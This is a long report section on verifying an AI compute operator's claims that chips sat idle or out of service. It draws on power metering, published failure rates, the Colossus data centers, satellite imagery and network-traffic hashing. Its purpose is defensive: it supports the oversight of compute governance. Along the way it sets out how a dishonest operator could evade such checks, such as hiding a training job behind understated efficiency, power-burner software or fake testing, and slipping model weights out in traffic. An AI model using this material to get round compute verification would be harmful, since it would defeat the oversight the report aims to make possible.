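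### Why a low reading is stronger evidence than a high one

An H100 can't do heavy computation on 72 W. Even the batch-1 runs, which did almost no work, kept the A100 at 189 W, more than twice what *The Model Parking Tax* measured on an A100 with a program loaded and nothing running. (The two studies may have used different versions of the A100.) If a trustworthy meter shows that a group of chips stayed near their idle draw for 90 days, those chips did not take part in a training run of any size. This inference holds only if the draw is close to idle, because a chip with a reduced power limit can still do a lot of work.

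A high power reading refutes a claim that the chips were idle, but it does not show what they were doing. They may have been training a forbidden model, running a declared job badly, recomputing discarded results, or doing calculations only to use electricity.

In-between readings are common in honest clusters, especially those that serve users. Lei and colleagues found that chips running long-lived services in the university cluster were almost inactive for 61% of the time they had a program loaded. They also used L40S chips to replay public records of the timing and length of real requests to commercial services, and the chips spent between 14% and 76% of the time waiting, depending on the service. An operator who says its inference chips were ready but short of customers is describing a common situation, and the power readings should show it.

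### The 100,000-chip cluster in two cases

The operator's 100,000 H100s would draw 70 MW if they all ran at their 700 W rating. The operator reports that, on average, 55,200 had jobs, 36,800 were idle and the rest were out of service.

To predict a meter reading, the verifier needs an estimate of the power a chip draws while running a job. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) models an H100 as drawing 700 W for 80% of each training step and about 100 W for the rest, while it waits for other chips, for an average of 580 W. A less efficient job might wait for half of each step and average 400 W. The table assumes that idle chips draw 72 W each and that chips out of service are switched off.

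| Case | Busy chips average 580 W | Busy chips average 400 W |
|---|---|---|
| 40% of available chips idle, as claimed | 34.7 MW | 24.7 MW |
| All available chips busy | 53.4 MW | 36.8 MW |

At 580 W per chip, using the idle chips would add 18.7 MW, or about 40 gigawatt-hours over the 90 days. That would raise energy use more than 50% above what the operator's account implies, and any decent meter would detect it.

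The verifier can still reach the wrong conclusion if it doesn't know how much power a busy chip draws. A reading of about 36 MW would be close to the draw expected from both an honest operator running power-intensive jobs (34.7 MW) and a cheating operator keeping every chip busy with low-power jobs (36.8 MW). The verifier should therefore meter servers that ran declared jobs separately from those the operator says were idle. It can then interpret the second group's readings without assuming how intensively the jobs used the chips.

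The university cluster is a rough comparison. Its chips used 41.6% of the energy they would have used running constantly at rated power, while the operator's account implies about 50%. An honestly reported cluster can therefore have an average as low as the operator's, though Lei and colleagues caution that a university cluster doesn't represent industry clusters.

Separate meters also let the verifier estimate how much work the idle chips could have done. If they averaged 100 W instead of 72 W, and a busy chip draws 580 W, the extra power would be enough to keep them busy for (100 − 72) ÷ (580 − 72), or about 5.5%, of the time. If they averaged 122 W, the figure would be about 10%, or 8 million of the 79 million chip-hours that supposedly had no work. But an H100 also draws 122 W with a program loaded and nothing running, so the meter can't show which happened. An honest operator can avoid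 this ambiguity by closing programs on idle chips or switching the servers off.

### Why power is a poor test of efficiency

An H100 draws about eight times as much power running a job as it does idle, but raising a busy chip's MFU changes its draw much less. On the line relating power to MFU for the A100, going from 24% to 40% MFU adds about 72 W to a draw of around 300 W. The line's average error on that chip was 11%, or about 33 W, equivalent to about 7 points of MFU. A verifier who measured a chip's power but otherwise knew only its type could easily mistake an MFU of 31% for 24%.

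An operator who understates its MFU could therefore hide a job among the declared ones, while the chips reported as idle really are idle. If the real MFU were 40%, the declared jobs would leave about 22,000 of their 55,000 chips free for the hidden job. If power on an H100 rose with MFU as it does on an A100, the cluster would draw about 4 MW more than the operator's account implies. This is roughly 12% of the expected power of the busy chips, no larger than the error of a line fitted to a range of jobs. Over 90 days the hidden job would get 48 million chip-hours, enough at 40% MFU for 6.8×10²⁵ operations.

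The same work can also take different amounts of energy. Lei and colleagues replayed requests to a service on eight chips, first spread evenly and then concentrated on a few of them. Concentrating the requests cut energy use to 56% of the even case while average utilization barely changed, though users waited longer for their answers. A lower power reading can therefore reflect better scheduling rather than less work.

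Power measurements are more useful when the verifier knows exactly what job should have been running. Enskat and Wiesner's 1% error, about 3 W on an A100, corresponds to less than one point of MFU. When the verifier re-runs a random segment of a declared job to check its speed, it can also record the power and compare it with the sealed meter's readings from the original run. Baker and colleagues propose something similar, which they call checking a workload's physical signature. The signature may include the pattern of power over time and the traffic in and out of the chips. They warn that an operator might squeeze a job into fewer chip-hours while imitating its expected signature, and they list designing tests against this as unfinished research.

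### Where to put the meters

A meter closer to the chips picks up less of the power used by other equipment, but the verifier then needs many more meters. The chips already have power sensors, and for two types of chip Enskat and Wiesner found that the sensor's readings rose and fell almost exactly in line with an external meter's. The two differed by a constant amount, which was the power used by the rest of the machine. But the operator's software reports the sensor readings. An independent meter for each chip would have to sit between the chip and its power supply, which Baker and colleagues say may require changing the server's design. This cluster would need 100,000 of these meters.

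Baker and colleagues suggest meters on the power distribution units that feed each server. The cluster has 12,500 eight-chip servers, so this is still a large job, but the equipment is ordinary. A server's reading includes its processors, fans and network cards, so the verifier should measure an idle server and a busy one for reference. *Green500* (2026) gives an example of routine metering, from measuring a Swiss cluster's efficiency for the ranking of that name. The Swiss cluster had 336 H100s, and distribution units in its racks reported power every second for the network and storage as well as the servers. For another set of measurements, the team mounted meters on the electrical rails above the racks and had to mix types because of what was available locally.

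Existing sensors can be wrong even when nobody has tampered with them. Ardestani and colleagues checked the power supplies in Meta's racks against an oscilloscope and against sensors on the panels that each feed several racks, and found that the power supplies consistently reported more power than the racks used. Taking the 70th percentile of each minute's readings removed most of the error. A verifier who used the raw readings would overstate what idle racks drew and might accuse an honest operator.

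Measuring power at the panels is a reasonable compromise. In Meta's design, each panel can supply up to 197.5 kW, enough for about eleven racks of 16 H100s, so roughly 600 panels would cover the cluster. A panel's reading combines idle and busy racks, but the operator could help by grouping its idle chips so that some panels supply only those.

A single meter for the whole building is the cheapest and least precise option. Meta's planning figures allot 150 MW to about 108,000 H100s, but the chips' rated power accounts for only half of that. The rest goes to processors, memory, fans, network switches, storage and losses in power conversion. At that ratio, the operator's 100,000 chips would need about 139 MW. Meta also set aside about 10% of each main switchboard's capacity for cooling and other mechanical systems. Their demand rises in summer and sometimes briefly exceeded the planned amount.

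An extra 18.7 MW would still be visible against that background, but a smaller violation might not be. A hidden job on 5,000 chips for 90 days would add about 2.5 MW, which is less than 2% of the building's capacity and much less than the cooling uses. At 40% MFU, the job would still perform 1.5×10²⁵ operations.

The verifier has to protect the meters wherever they are. Baker and colleagues recommend tamper-evident packaging and cameras, inspections for hidden power cables and unmetered backup generators, and comparisons of the readings with the heat the building gives off. Readings should come often, or at random times, so that the operator can't pause a job just before each one. To protect the operator's secrets, inspectors could read the logs on site under supervision, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does at nuclear facilities, and the operator could open a random sample of the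 meters to check that they contain only metering equipment.

### Artificial loads

Chips in a large training job compute and then exchange data roughly in step, so their power rises and falls together. According to *EasyRider* (2026), an H100's draw drops by about 80% within milliseconds when communication starts. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* calculates that 100,000 H100s in step would produce swings of 66.7 MW. Such swings can damage power equipment and destabilize the grid, so operators smooth them out.

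Operators can keep power draw high by giving the chips pointless work. Meta wrote a small program that keeps the matrix units busy whenever the real job leaves them free. It can draw nearly 800 W on a GB200, two-thirds of the chip's maximum, and it slows the real job by less than 3%. *Grid Integration of AI Data Centers* (2026) describes a related Nvidia feature, a "power burner" mode that controls how a cluster's power comes down when a job ends.

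An operator whose supposedly idle chips draw a lot of power might attribute the draw to power-smoothing software. If the 36,800 idle H100s ran a burner at two-thirds of their rated power, the cluster would draw about 49 MW, most of the way from the 34.7 MW of the honest case to the 53.4 MW of the dishonest one. But smoothing is meant to fill short gaps in a job and soften its start and end, so a company has no obvious reason to burn an extra 14 MW for weeks on chips that have no job. The verifier can require operators to declare their smoothing software in advance and run it only on chips that have a job.

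Smoothing also interferes with the counters that measure how often a chip's matrix units are active. Meta's program runs on those units, so the counters would record its pointless work as utilization, and a job with an MFU of 24% might show a much higher figure. Memory traffic can help to distinguish this work from real training, which needs both the matrix units and memory. Meta's program uses only data held in the chip's registers, its smallest and fastest storage, so a chip running nothing else would have busy matrix units and almost no memory traffic. An operator could write a burner that also uses memory, but that memory use would be harder to justify.

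*EasyRider* proposes storing energy in each rack instead, so that changes in the power drawn from the grid are spread over thirty seconds or more. This adds no computation, and a meter on the grid side still measures the servers' average power nearly correctly. That meter misses the second-by-second pattern that a signature check needs, so the verifier should put its meter between the storage and the servers.

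### What outsiders can estimate

A verifier without access to the site can still learn something from ordinary satellite photographs, which the Federation of American Scientists examines in *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. Epoch AI, a research organization, counts the cooling towers and chillers in such images, estimates how much heat they can remove, and uses that to estimate the site's power. For xAI's Colossus data center in Memphis, this gave 200 to 500 MW, compared with a published expected capacity of 300 MW.

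If an estimate for the operator's 139 MW building had the same relative spread, it would run from about 93 to 230 MW. An estimate with that range could reveal that an operator who declares 100,000 chips has built cooling for 400,000, but it couldn't distinguish chips that draw 35 MW from chips that draw 53 MW. The method also measures how much heat the equipment could remove, not how much it is removing, because a photograph doesn't show how fast the fans are spinning. Some Amazon buildings may have no clearly visible cooling equipment.

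The Federation of American Scientists concludes that photographs are better for tracking construction than activity, because a finished data center changes little on the outside. It suggests thermal infrared images as a next step, since walls, chillers and substations give off heat. HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026, can take such images at a resolution of up to 3.5 metres. Each image would show the heat at one moment, so checking a 90-day claim would take many images, taken on days the operator couldn't predict.

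Electricity suppliers' records would be more useful, because they show the energy a site bought over the whole period. They leave out any electricity the site generates itself. In April 2025, aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines at Colossus, where the permits offered to xAI had covered 15. A verifier using these records therefore also has to count the site's generators, and photographs are well suited to that.

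## Checking a claim of failures and maintenance

The operator says that 8% of its chip-hours, about 17 million, went to failures and maintenance. That is equivalent to 1,000 of the cluster's 12,500 servers being out of service for all 90 days. Large clusters break down constantly, and their owners have published a good deal about it, but most of the figures show how often a failure stops a training job, which is a poor guide to how many chips are unfit to run.

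### Four events that operators call downtime

When a chip fails, its whole server usually goes out of service, because engineers have to restart the machine or open it. One failed H100 therefore takes eight chips offline until the repair is complete.

The same failure can also stop the whole job that the server was running, because the chips in most large training jobs work in step and have to restart together from the last saved copy of the model. A job on 50,000 chips might stand still for ten minutes because of one eight-chip server, but the other 49,992 chips are healthy and still assigned to the job. Their lost time lowers the job's MFU but not the cluster's availability.

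Planned maintenance includes firmware updates, driver updates and security patches. *TrainMover* (2024), a paper on keeping jobs running through interruptions, notes that AI hardware needs these often because it uses the newest technology. An operator can update a few servers at a time or shut down the whole cluster.

New servers also stay out of service until they pass testing. At Reflection AI, every server that joins the fleet or returns from repair must first pass a 2 to 2.5 hour test that stresses its chips, processors and network links.

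| Event | What stops | Factor it lowers |
|---|---|---|
| A server fails | Eight chips, until the repair is complete | Availability |
| A failure elsewhere interrupts a job | Every chip in that job, usually for minutes | MFU |
| Rolling maintenance | A few servers at a time | Availability |
| Cluster-wide maintenance or outage | Every chip | Availability |
| Testing after installation | The new servers | Availability |

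An operator who includes restarts in its MFU and then claims them again as downtime counts the same lost work twice. Chips may also be doing other work during time that is reported as lost to a run. Reflection AI's pretraining run took 21.9 days, and the company counts 1.7 of them as unproductive for the run because it was using the cluster for other purposes. That is 8% of the time, the same share that the operator attributes to failures and maintenance.

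### How often training jobs stop

Engineers measure the effect of interruptions with goodput, the share of a job's time that goes into effective training. Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* of a system that spends 10% of its time recovering from errors and so has a goodput of 90% of its normal throughput.

The best-known log, in Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), covers 54 days of training on about 16,000 H100s, during which the job stopped 466 times. Meta planned 47 of the stops, for maintenance or configuration changes, and the other 419 were unexpected. Confirmed or suspected hardware problems accounted for about 78% of the unexpected stops. The job still spent more than 90% of its time on useful training, and engineers had to intervene significantly only three times.

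*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day for a newer Meta job on about 32,000 chips, compared with about 3.8 calculated from the Llama 3 log. Faulty GPU computation had been the most common cause of interruptions, but it fell to fourth, and faulty memory became the most common, after Meta fixed specific faults and got faster at isolating malfunctioning chips.

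| Job | Unexpected stops per 1,000 chips per day | Share of time spent training |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's OPT, 992 A100s | about 2.9 | 44% |
| Meta's Llama 3, about 16,000 H100s | 0.47 | over 90% |
| Meta, about 32,000 chips | 0.29 | 95–97% |
| Reflection AI, 6,144 GB300s | 0.83 | 77%, or 92% after fixes |

Each stop rate is the published count divided by the number of chips and the number of days, and Reflection AI's rate includes all 103 of its recoveries. The OPT figures come from two surveys of earlier work. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) reports more than 40 interruptions in two weeks, and *ReviveMoE* (2026) reports that 56% of training time was spent dealing with failures.

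Goodput depends on recovery software as much as on hardware. In *Gemini* (2023), Google reports that keeping spare copies of the model in memory, instead of reloading it from storage, raised the largest job's goodput from 85% to 97%. Google later let jobs continue on the remaining chips when some failed. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that each interruption then lasted tens of seconds instead of ten minutes or more, and that the chips spent 93.4% of the run computing. That run covered several groups of 8,960 chips in different data centers, so its lower goodput may reflect its larger scale.

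People also stop jobs on purpose. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) counts 9,582 manual interruptions in three months, mostly because engineers wanted to change the code or test a new configuration. According to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), ByteDance also detected 38,236 failures with a clear error message and 5,948 without one. Manual interruptions therefore made up almost a fifth of the stops. A verifier can learn very little about how many chips were broken from the number of stopped jobs in an operator's log.

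### How long broken servers stay out

To estimate availability, the verifier needs the time between failures and the time each repair takes:

availability = mean time to failure ÷ (mean time to failure + mean time to repair)

Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, measured failures and maintenance at Delta, a University of Illinois system with 1,168 Nvidia chips. They matched 855 days of error logs with records from the software that assigns jobs. On average, a server ran 67 hours before an error and took 0.3 hours to return to service, so it was available about 99.5% of the time (67 ÷ 67.3).

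A verifier who compared the operator's 92% with 99.5% would judge the operator too harshly. The repair time mainly covers waiting for a server's other jobs to finish and then rebooting it. If the server still fails its health check, it stays out of service until someone replaces the chip, and Cui and colleagues give no typical time for a replacement. Even without a replacement, one incident took 23 hours, and some reboots took up to 48 hours.

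The 67-hour figure also needs care, because it counts every logged error as a server failure. At that rate, the operator's 12,500 servers would have about 4,500 failures a day, compared with 29 at Meta's rate of 2.3 per 1,000 servers. A few bad chips also lower the Delta average, which rises to 190 hours without the worst ones. Combining Delta's failure rate with a repair time from another source would give a meaningless availability figure, such as 74% with 23-hour repairs.

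Long repairs matter most, but there is little evidence on them. *ReviveMoE* cites IBM's report that 2 to 5% of hardware on its AI clusters fails each month, with many failures needing repair by the vendor. Two Nvidia engineers, Hoffman and Smith (2026), say in their talk *Operating Tens of Thousands of GPUs on Hyperscalers* that a 0.01% failure rate guarantees a failure every day in a fleet of 10,000 chips. If 0.01% of chips fail each day, about 2.4% of eight-chip servers fail each month, which is within IBM's range. The engineers' figure is illustrative rather than measured, so the agreement is only mildly reassuring.

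### What a cluster of 100,000 chips should lose

The average number of servers out of service is roughly the number that fail each day multiplied by the number of days each stays out. The table applies this to the operator's 12,500 servers under two sets of assumptions, one favouring high availability and one generous to the operator.

| Cause | Low estimate | Servers out | High estimate | Servers out |
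|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short faults | 2.3 per 1,000 servers a day, 1 day each | 29 | 3.8 per 1,000 servers a day, 2 days each | 95 |
| Vendor repairs | 2% of servers a month, 7 days each | 58 | 5% of servers a month, 21 days each | 438 |
| Cluster-wide outages | Half a day in 90 | 69 | Two days in 90 | 278 |
| Total | | 156 (1.2%) | | 811 (6.5%) |

The failure rates come from Meta and IBM. Vendor repair times and outage lengths are assumptions, which a verifier should replace with the operator's contract terms and records. Delta had eight system-wide outages in 855 days, or about one every 107 days, so assuming one outage in 90 days is reasonable. The first two rows overlap because some short faults turn into vendor repairs, so both totals are slightly too high.

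Expected availability is therefore between 93.5% and 98.8%, and the operator's 92% is just below that range. The operator reports 1,000 unavailable servers, 189 more than the high estimate. Those 189 servers would provide about 3 million chip-hours, enough at 40% MFU for about 0.5×10²⁵ operations, or half of the EU's threshold. The reported figure exceeds the low estimate by 844 servers, which could do about 2×10²⁵ operations.

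The result depends mostly on how long vendor repairs take. For vendor repairs alone to explain 1,000 missing servers, the average repair would have to take 48 days at IBM's highest failure rate and 120 days at its lowest. An operator with a normal service contract would find 48 days hard to justify, but an operator who can't import spare parts might not.

### Spare servers and restart time

Operators keep spare servers so that a job can resume without waiting for repairs. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes training a language model on 480 chips in 60 servers, with four more servers as spares, and reports hardware problems almost every week. Google's newest training system has 9,216 chips, and Jouppi and colleagues describe running four large jobs on it with 11% of the chips left as spares.

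Cui and colleagues simulated a month-long job that needed 800 chips at all times. If recovery from a failure took 40 minutes, the job needed 20% more chips than it used. Cutting recovery to five minutes reduced the extra to 5%. Holding back 8% of chips is therefore well within a reasonable range, but the operator has to report them as idle, not as out of service. Spare chips may also be in use. Reflection AI, for example, kept two of the 18 servers in each rack as spares and ran lower-priority work on them.

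Restart time has a larger effect when jobs are big. If the operator's 55,200 busy chips were all in one job, Meta's rate of 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day would mean about 16 stops a day. With ten-minute restarts, the job would lose 11% of its time, or 13 million chip-hours over the period. Ten jobs of 5,520 chips each would lose about 1%, because a failure in one would not stop the others.

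Those 13 million chip-hours are three-quarters of the operator's claim for failures and maintenance, and an honest operator could easily have counted them there by mistake. The verifier should ask whether the 24% MFU is an average over all the time the jobs held their chips, including restarts, or only over the time they were making progress. Reflection AI's 18%, for example, covers only the steps its run executed. Multiplying it by the run's 77% goodput gives about 14% of the chips' peak over the whole run.

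At 100,000 chips, Salpekar and colleagues expected a failure every 18 minutes and a ten-minute restart each time, which leaves 44% of the time for training. They changed the software so that only the affected group of servers restarts while the others continue, which cut the lost time to three minutes per failure and raised the share of time spent training to 80%. But the failure rate from their 32,000-chip job would mean a failure every 50 minutes at 100,000 chips, and the old method would then also reach 80%. Larger jobs might fail more often per server, or the 18-minute estimate might be too pessimistic. A verifier shouldn't accept 44% as normal for a large cluster based on this one estimate.

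### Checking the operator's records

The operator's claim comes to 90,000 server-days out of service, which the verifier can check against known failure rates. If a typical outage lasted one day, the claim implies 90,000 outages, or about seven per server. Meta's rate would give about 2,600 outages. If a typical outage was a 14-day repair, the claim implies about 6,400 repairs, or one for every two servers. IBM's rates would give between 750 and 1,875 repairs.

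The best published failure rates for comparison come from hardware of similar age and use. Most of Delta's severe memory errors came during its testing phase, so a cluster in its first months should fail more often. Delta's newest chips, which were mostly idle, had errors far less often than its older ones, and Cui and colleagues think low use is the likely reason. An operator that says 40% of its working chips had no job should therefore expect fewer failures than Meta had on a cluster training around the clock.

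The verifier should also ask for a list of the servers that were out of service, with serial numbers, dates and causes. Real failures cluster on particular machines. At Delta, one chip accounted for 99% of the most common type of memory error. Meta traced 37 interruptions caused by corrupted calculations to seven servers. A list in which failures are spread evenly across the cluster, or every repair takes the same time, is probably invented.

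For each entry, the chips' error messages, the server's removal from the job scheduler and the reboot should appear in the right order in separate logs. Cui and colleagues used this kind of matching to study failures. The operator controls all of these logs, so it should file a cryptographic fingerprint of each day's logs on that day, so that any later changes can be detected.

Repairs leave physical evidence that is harder to fake. The verifier can compare the vendor's records of replaced parts with the serial numbers of the declared chips. Inspectors can also visit a random sample of the servers currently on the list. If the operator invented one entry in ten, a sample of 50 would include at least one of them more than 99% of the time. Each chip should appear only once as a replaced part, so that the operator can't show inspectors the same broken chip every quarter.

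This test is limited because many genuine outages require no new parts. A reboot fixes some faults, and corrupted calculations can keep a server out of service for a long time without any visible damage. Meta's investigations of such cases took between several hours and several days. For outages that need no parts, the verifier has to rely on logs and on power readings, which should fall when a server leaves service. Readings should be high only during tests. At 29 repairs a day, with a 2.5-hour test for each, only about three servers would be under test at a time on average.

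### Honest reasons for a very high figure

When downtime is far above the published range, the verifier should first ask about the largest outages, because one or two events can explain most of the excess. The verifier can then check those events with people other than the operator.

New hardware is the most likely honest explanation. *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) says its language models were trained on a brand-new cluster, which made faulty chips more likely and required occasional maintenance and performance tests. A system's design can also delay its start. Google could not use any of the 1,024 chips in one of its older systems until it had installed and tested all of them, so a late delivery held up the whole system. In its later systems, each rack of 64 chips enters service separately.

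If the operator added 20,000 chips during the period and spent 30 days testing them, the testing would account for about 14 million of the 17 million chip-hours. Delivery records and the date when the servers first drew power can confirm the timing. But the operator could plausibly pass off a hidden job as testing, because a stress test and a training run can draw similar power. The verifier should count a short acceptance test as downtime and require the operator to declare anything longer as a workload, with code that the verifier can re-run.

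Cooling faults can disable many servers at once, because overheated server rooms cause memory and connection errors. But they rarely stop training. Only 2 of the 678 interruptions that Salpekar and colleagues list came from the cooling system. A claim that cooling caused a large loss should therefore come with temperature records, and the affected servers should be near each other.

A power failure can shut down the whole cluster, and each full day adds 1.1 percentage points to downtime. Reflection AI had several power events that made its entire fleet unusable, and a tornado caused one of Delta's outages. The grid company can confirm the date and length of a cut. (Long-term limits on the electricity supply are a different claim, because the chips are fit to run.)

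A defect in one component can also affect many servers in a short time. Meta saw a growing number of storage drives fail because a firmware bug blocked servers from writing to them. The manufacturer and other customers should know about such a fault, so the verifier can ask them whether the same part failed elsewhere.

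## Checking a claim that chips had no work

The operator's remaining claim is that 40% of its working chips had no job. Over the 90 days that comes to 79 million chip-hours, or an average of 36,800 idle H100s. These hours would be very useful to an operator that was cheating, because a working chip with no declared job could start a hidden one within minutes. But honest companies also leave large numbers of working chips unused, for several reasons.

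### Why working chips go unused

Some chips are unused because no building is ready for them. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said on a podcast in 2025 that he had "a bunch of chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in", according to TechRadar's *You may actually have a bunch of chips sitting in inventory*. He lacked finished buildings close to enough electricity.

Other chips are in their racks but lack power or cooling. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026), a history of the data center xAI opened in Memphis in 2024, contains a probable case. Its estimate of the site's working capacity fell from 276,000 to 209,000 H100-equivalents (a unit that counts a faster chip as several H100s) in September 2025, when photographs showed that builders had removed some chillers and had apparently not yet connected a new substation. The estimate recovered in November, when the substation was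 due to start supplying power. If those dates are right, the equivalent of 67,000 H100s had no cooling for 51 days, a total of 82 million chip-hours, which is slightly more than the operator in the worked example has to explain.

Companies that serve users also keep chips free for busy hours. Without enough spare capacity, Anthropic throttled paying subscribers at peak times until it rented more in May 2026, as Tom's Hardware reports. Research clusters also have lulls between experiments. The Information notes that companies can run finished models much more steadily, so a claim that chips were idle between experiments is more plausible for a research cluster than for one that answers users' questions.

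A chip may also be a poor match for the operator's jobs, or the operator may have too few customers. Both explanations came up when xAI gave up Colossus 1.

Companies that sell software for cutting cloud bills also publish surveys of GPU use, but a verifier should give these surveys little weight. The companies profit from finding waste, and they tend to survey their own customers, who had a reason to look for it. Most of those customers rent a few machines for small jobs, so their usage is a poor guide to a cluster of 100,000 chips under one owner. The surveys also often report "GPU utilization", which can be low even on a chip that has a job.

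### Colossus 1

SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026. In May, its AI division, SpaceXAI, announced in *New Compute Partnership with Anthropic* (2026) that Anthropic, a direct competitor, would get access to Colossus 1 and its more than 220,000 chips. According to IBTimes UK's *'Can't Beat Them, Rent to Them'*, the New York Times reported later that year that the site had used less than half of its computing capacity during 2025.

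Journalists and analysts have explained this in different ways. The Next Web's *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, attributes the lease to technical trouble. SpaceX wanted to train its Grok models on Colossus 1 and two other sites together, but the others were more than 10 miles away and the connections were too slow. The investment bank Mirae Asset, cited by Tom's Hardware, points to the mixture of about 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 20,000 GB200s. If one training job runs on all three, the fast chips have to wait for the slow ones at every step. In a post quoted on programmer Simon Willison's blog, Musk wrote that training had already moved to a newer site, Colossus 2.

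The Next Web says SpaceX had no surplus capacity, which seems to contradict the New York Times. Both accounts may describe the same chips, since capacity that a company can't use for its own work is surplus to that company. Weak demand for Grok probably also contributed to the lease. Grok's downloads fell from 20 million in January 2026 to 8.3 million in April, though this was too late to explain low use in 2025.

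xAI could have run a separate job on each type of chip, which weakens the argument about mixed chips. Its 150,000 H100s alone would have made one of the largest uniform clusters in the world. Anthropic also found a use for the whole site almost immediately, serving Claude to its users. "These chips don't suit our work" can therefore explain why an honest operator left them idle, but a verifier should not treat it as a limit on what a dishonest operator could have done with them.

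The "less than half" figure is also ambiguous. If it means that over half of the chips had no job, Colossus 1 is a precedent for claiming even more idle chips than the operator does. If it means that the chips ran at less than half of their peak speed, every chip could still have been busy, since few training jobs reach an MFU of 50%. Tom's Hardware confuses the two measures when it calls xAI's 11% MFU "GPU utilization" and concludes that 89% of the computing power went to waste, though no cluster could have recovered most of that 89%.

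Whatever the figure measures, outsiders could not see it at the time. Epoch AI's history of the site in 2025 follows chips, chillers and substations, which an owner needs whether or not the chips are in use. The low use became public only because people inside the company talked to reporters or passed on documents.

### Why missing records prove nothing

When an operator shows a verifier a scheduler log with no job on 36,800 chips, the chips may have been idle, or they may have run a job that the operator kept out of its records. The log looks the same in both cases. Daily fingerprints of the log don't solve this problem, because a job that never entered the log is also missing from the fingerprinted version.

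The verifier needs evidence that would look different depending on whether the claim is true. Some of it exists without any preparation, because other people hold it or the operator created it for its own purposes. The rest exists only if someone installed a measuring instrument before the period began.

| Evidence | Can the verifier get it afterwards? | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery records and seals on crates | Records yes, seals no | Whether chips were ever installed |
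| Electricity and cooling capacity | Yes | How many chips could run at once |
| Meters on servers or panels | No | Whether particular groups of chips worked |
| Traffic between servers | No | Whether servers worked on a job together |
| Traffic in and out of the site | No | Whether results could have left |
| Job queues, purchases and rentals | Yes | Whether the operator acted as if it had chips to spare |

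### Installation

Storage in crates is the easiest explanation to check, because a crated chip can't compute anything. Inspectors can seal the crates, record the serial numbers and check at the end of the period whether the seals are intact. Without seals, a crate that inspectors find closed on day 90 could have been open on day 40, although moving thousands of chips in and out of servers would take a lot of labour and leave signs of wear.

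Inspectors need to see the chips because announcements are unreliable. In January 2026 Musk said that Colossus 2 had reached a gigawatt, with 550,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. According to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*, a satellite image from Epoch AI suggested that the site had only 350 MW of cooling. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) estimates that the site's first 110,000 chips needed 239 MW, or about 2.2 kW per chip, including supporting equipment. At that rate, 350 MW of cooling could support about 160,000 chips.

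Many of the other 390,000 chips may not have been at the site, so they can't be assumed to have been idle. Epoch AI estimates from images and SpaceX's own disclosures that the site had about 220,000 chips in April and at least 440,000 in June. In January the rest might have been in a warehouse or still at the factory, and a photograph of the roof can't show which. An operator that declared 550,000 chips based on such an announcement and later said most had been idle would be claiming idle time for chips it did not yet own. The verifier should count each chip's capacity from the day it arrives.

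### Electricity and cooling

An operator can't run more chips than its site can power and cool. Epoch AI estimates that the first 100,000 H100s at Colossus 1 needed 139 MW, including the equipment around them, so the 55,200 chips that had jobs in the worked example would need about 77 MW. Suppose the operator says that its other 36,800 working chips had no electricity. If its supply contract, substation and generators limit the site to 77 MW, it could not have run those chips at full power alongside the declared jobs. If the site could draw 128 MW, enough for all 92,000 working chips, the explanation is false.

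The limit applies to the site's total power, so a verifier can't use it to determine which chips ran. An operator that overstated how many chips its declared jobs needed could run a hidden job within the same 77 MW. It could also spread the power over more chips by lowering each chip's power cap. A shortage of electricity is therefore good evidence, but only about chips beyond the site's limit.

Counting cooling equipment from above can give a good estimate of a cluster's capacity, but not of how much the cluster is used. SemiAnalysis' *xAI's Colossus 2* counted 119 chillers at the site in August 2025 and estimated that they provided about 200 MW of cooling, enough for about 110,000 chips. SpaceX's filing for its share sale later described a first cluster of about 110,000 chips and 210 MW.

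The verifier also has to check for power generated outside the site. To power Colossus 2 quickly, xAI installed gas turbines across the state border in Mississippi. An inspector who checked only the site in Tennessee would have underestimated its power supply.

### Meters and networks

Meters on the power cables provide the best evidence about chips that were installed and powered. As the power measurements showed, a group of H100s that stays near 72 W each for 90 days took no part in any large training run. But the meters have to record continuously from the start of the period the claim covers, so meters that the verifier installs after becoming suspicious can only support claims about later periods.

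Network traffic is a second, independent signal. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device on every link between a data center and the outside world. The device sends the verifier only hashes, which are short cryptographic fingerprints, of all the data that passes. The operator has to store the original data. If the verifier later challenges a particular hour, the operator sends the stored data for that hour to a protected facility, which checks that it matches the hashes and that the declared work accounts for it.

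The device also overwrites spare fields in the data's headers and adjusts the timing of messages, since an operator could use either to smuggle information out. Both sides contribute to the random numbers that fill the fields, so neither can hide a message in them. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration model to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. They designed the device to fit existing sites of 100,000 chips or more.

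The volume of outside traffic alone is a poor test of whether chips were idle, because training can run for weeks while sending little out. A model with 500 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 500 gigabytes, which a single 100-gigabit-per-second link could carry in 40 seconds. Cankaya and colleagues assume about 200 bytes of packaging for every token sent to users, so a service that sends a million tokens a second would produce 500 gigabytes of packaging in 42 minutes. An operator could easily hide a stolen copy of the model in that traffic if nobody checked the contents.

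Even with checks, the device is meant to keep a hidden job's results from leaving through the network, but it doesn't stop the job from running. The operator could use the model on site or carry it out on a disk. The proposal also requires physical monitoring of the site because of the disk risk.

Traffic between the servers is better evidence of whether they worked. Chips that train a model together exchange data at every step, while idle servers send one another almost nothing. Cankaya and colleagues suggest extra taps on this internal network, which could record the numbers that chips use in their calculations, though they leave the feasibility of this to later work. A simpler counter on each network switch would record only how much data passed, but that may be enough to check a claim of idleness. The counter would miss a hidden job that stayed within a single server, but this matters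 little for large training runs, which need many servers.

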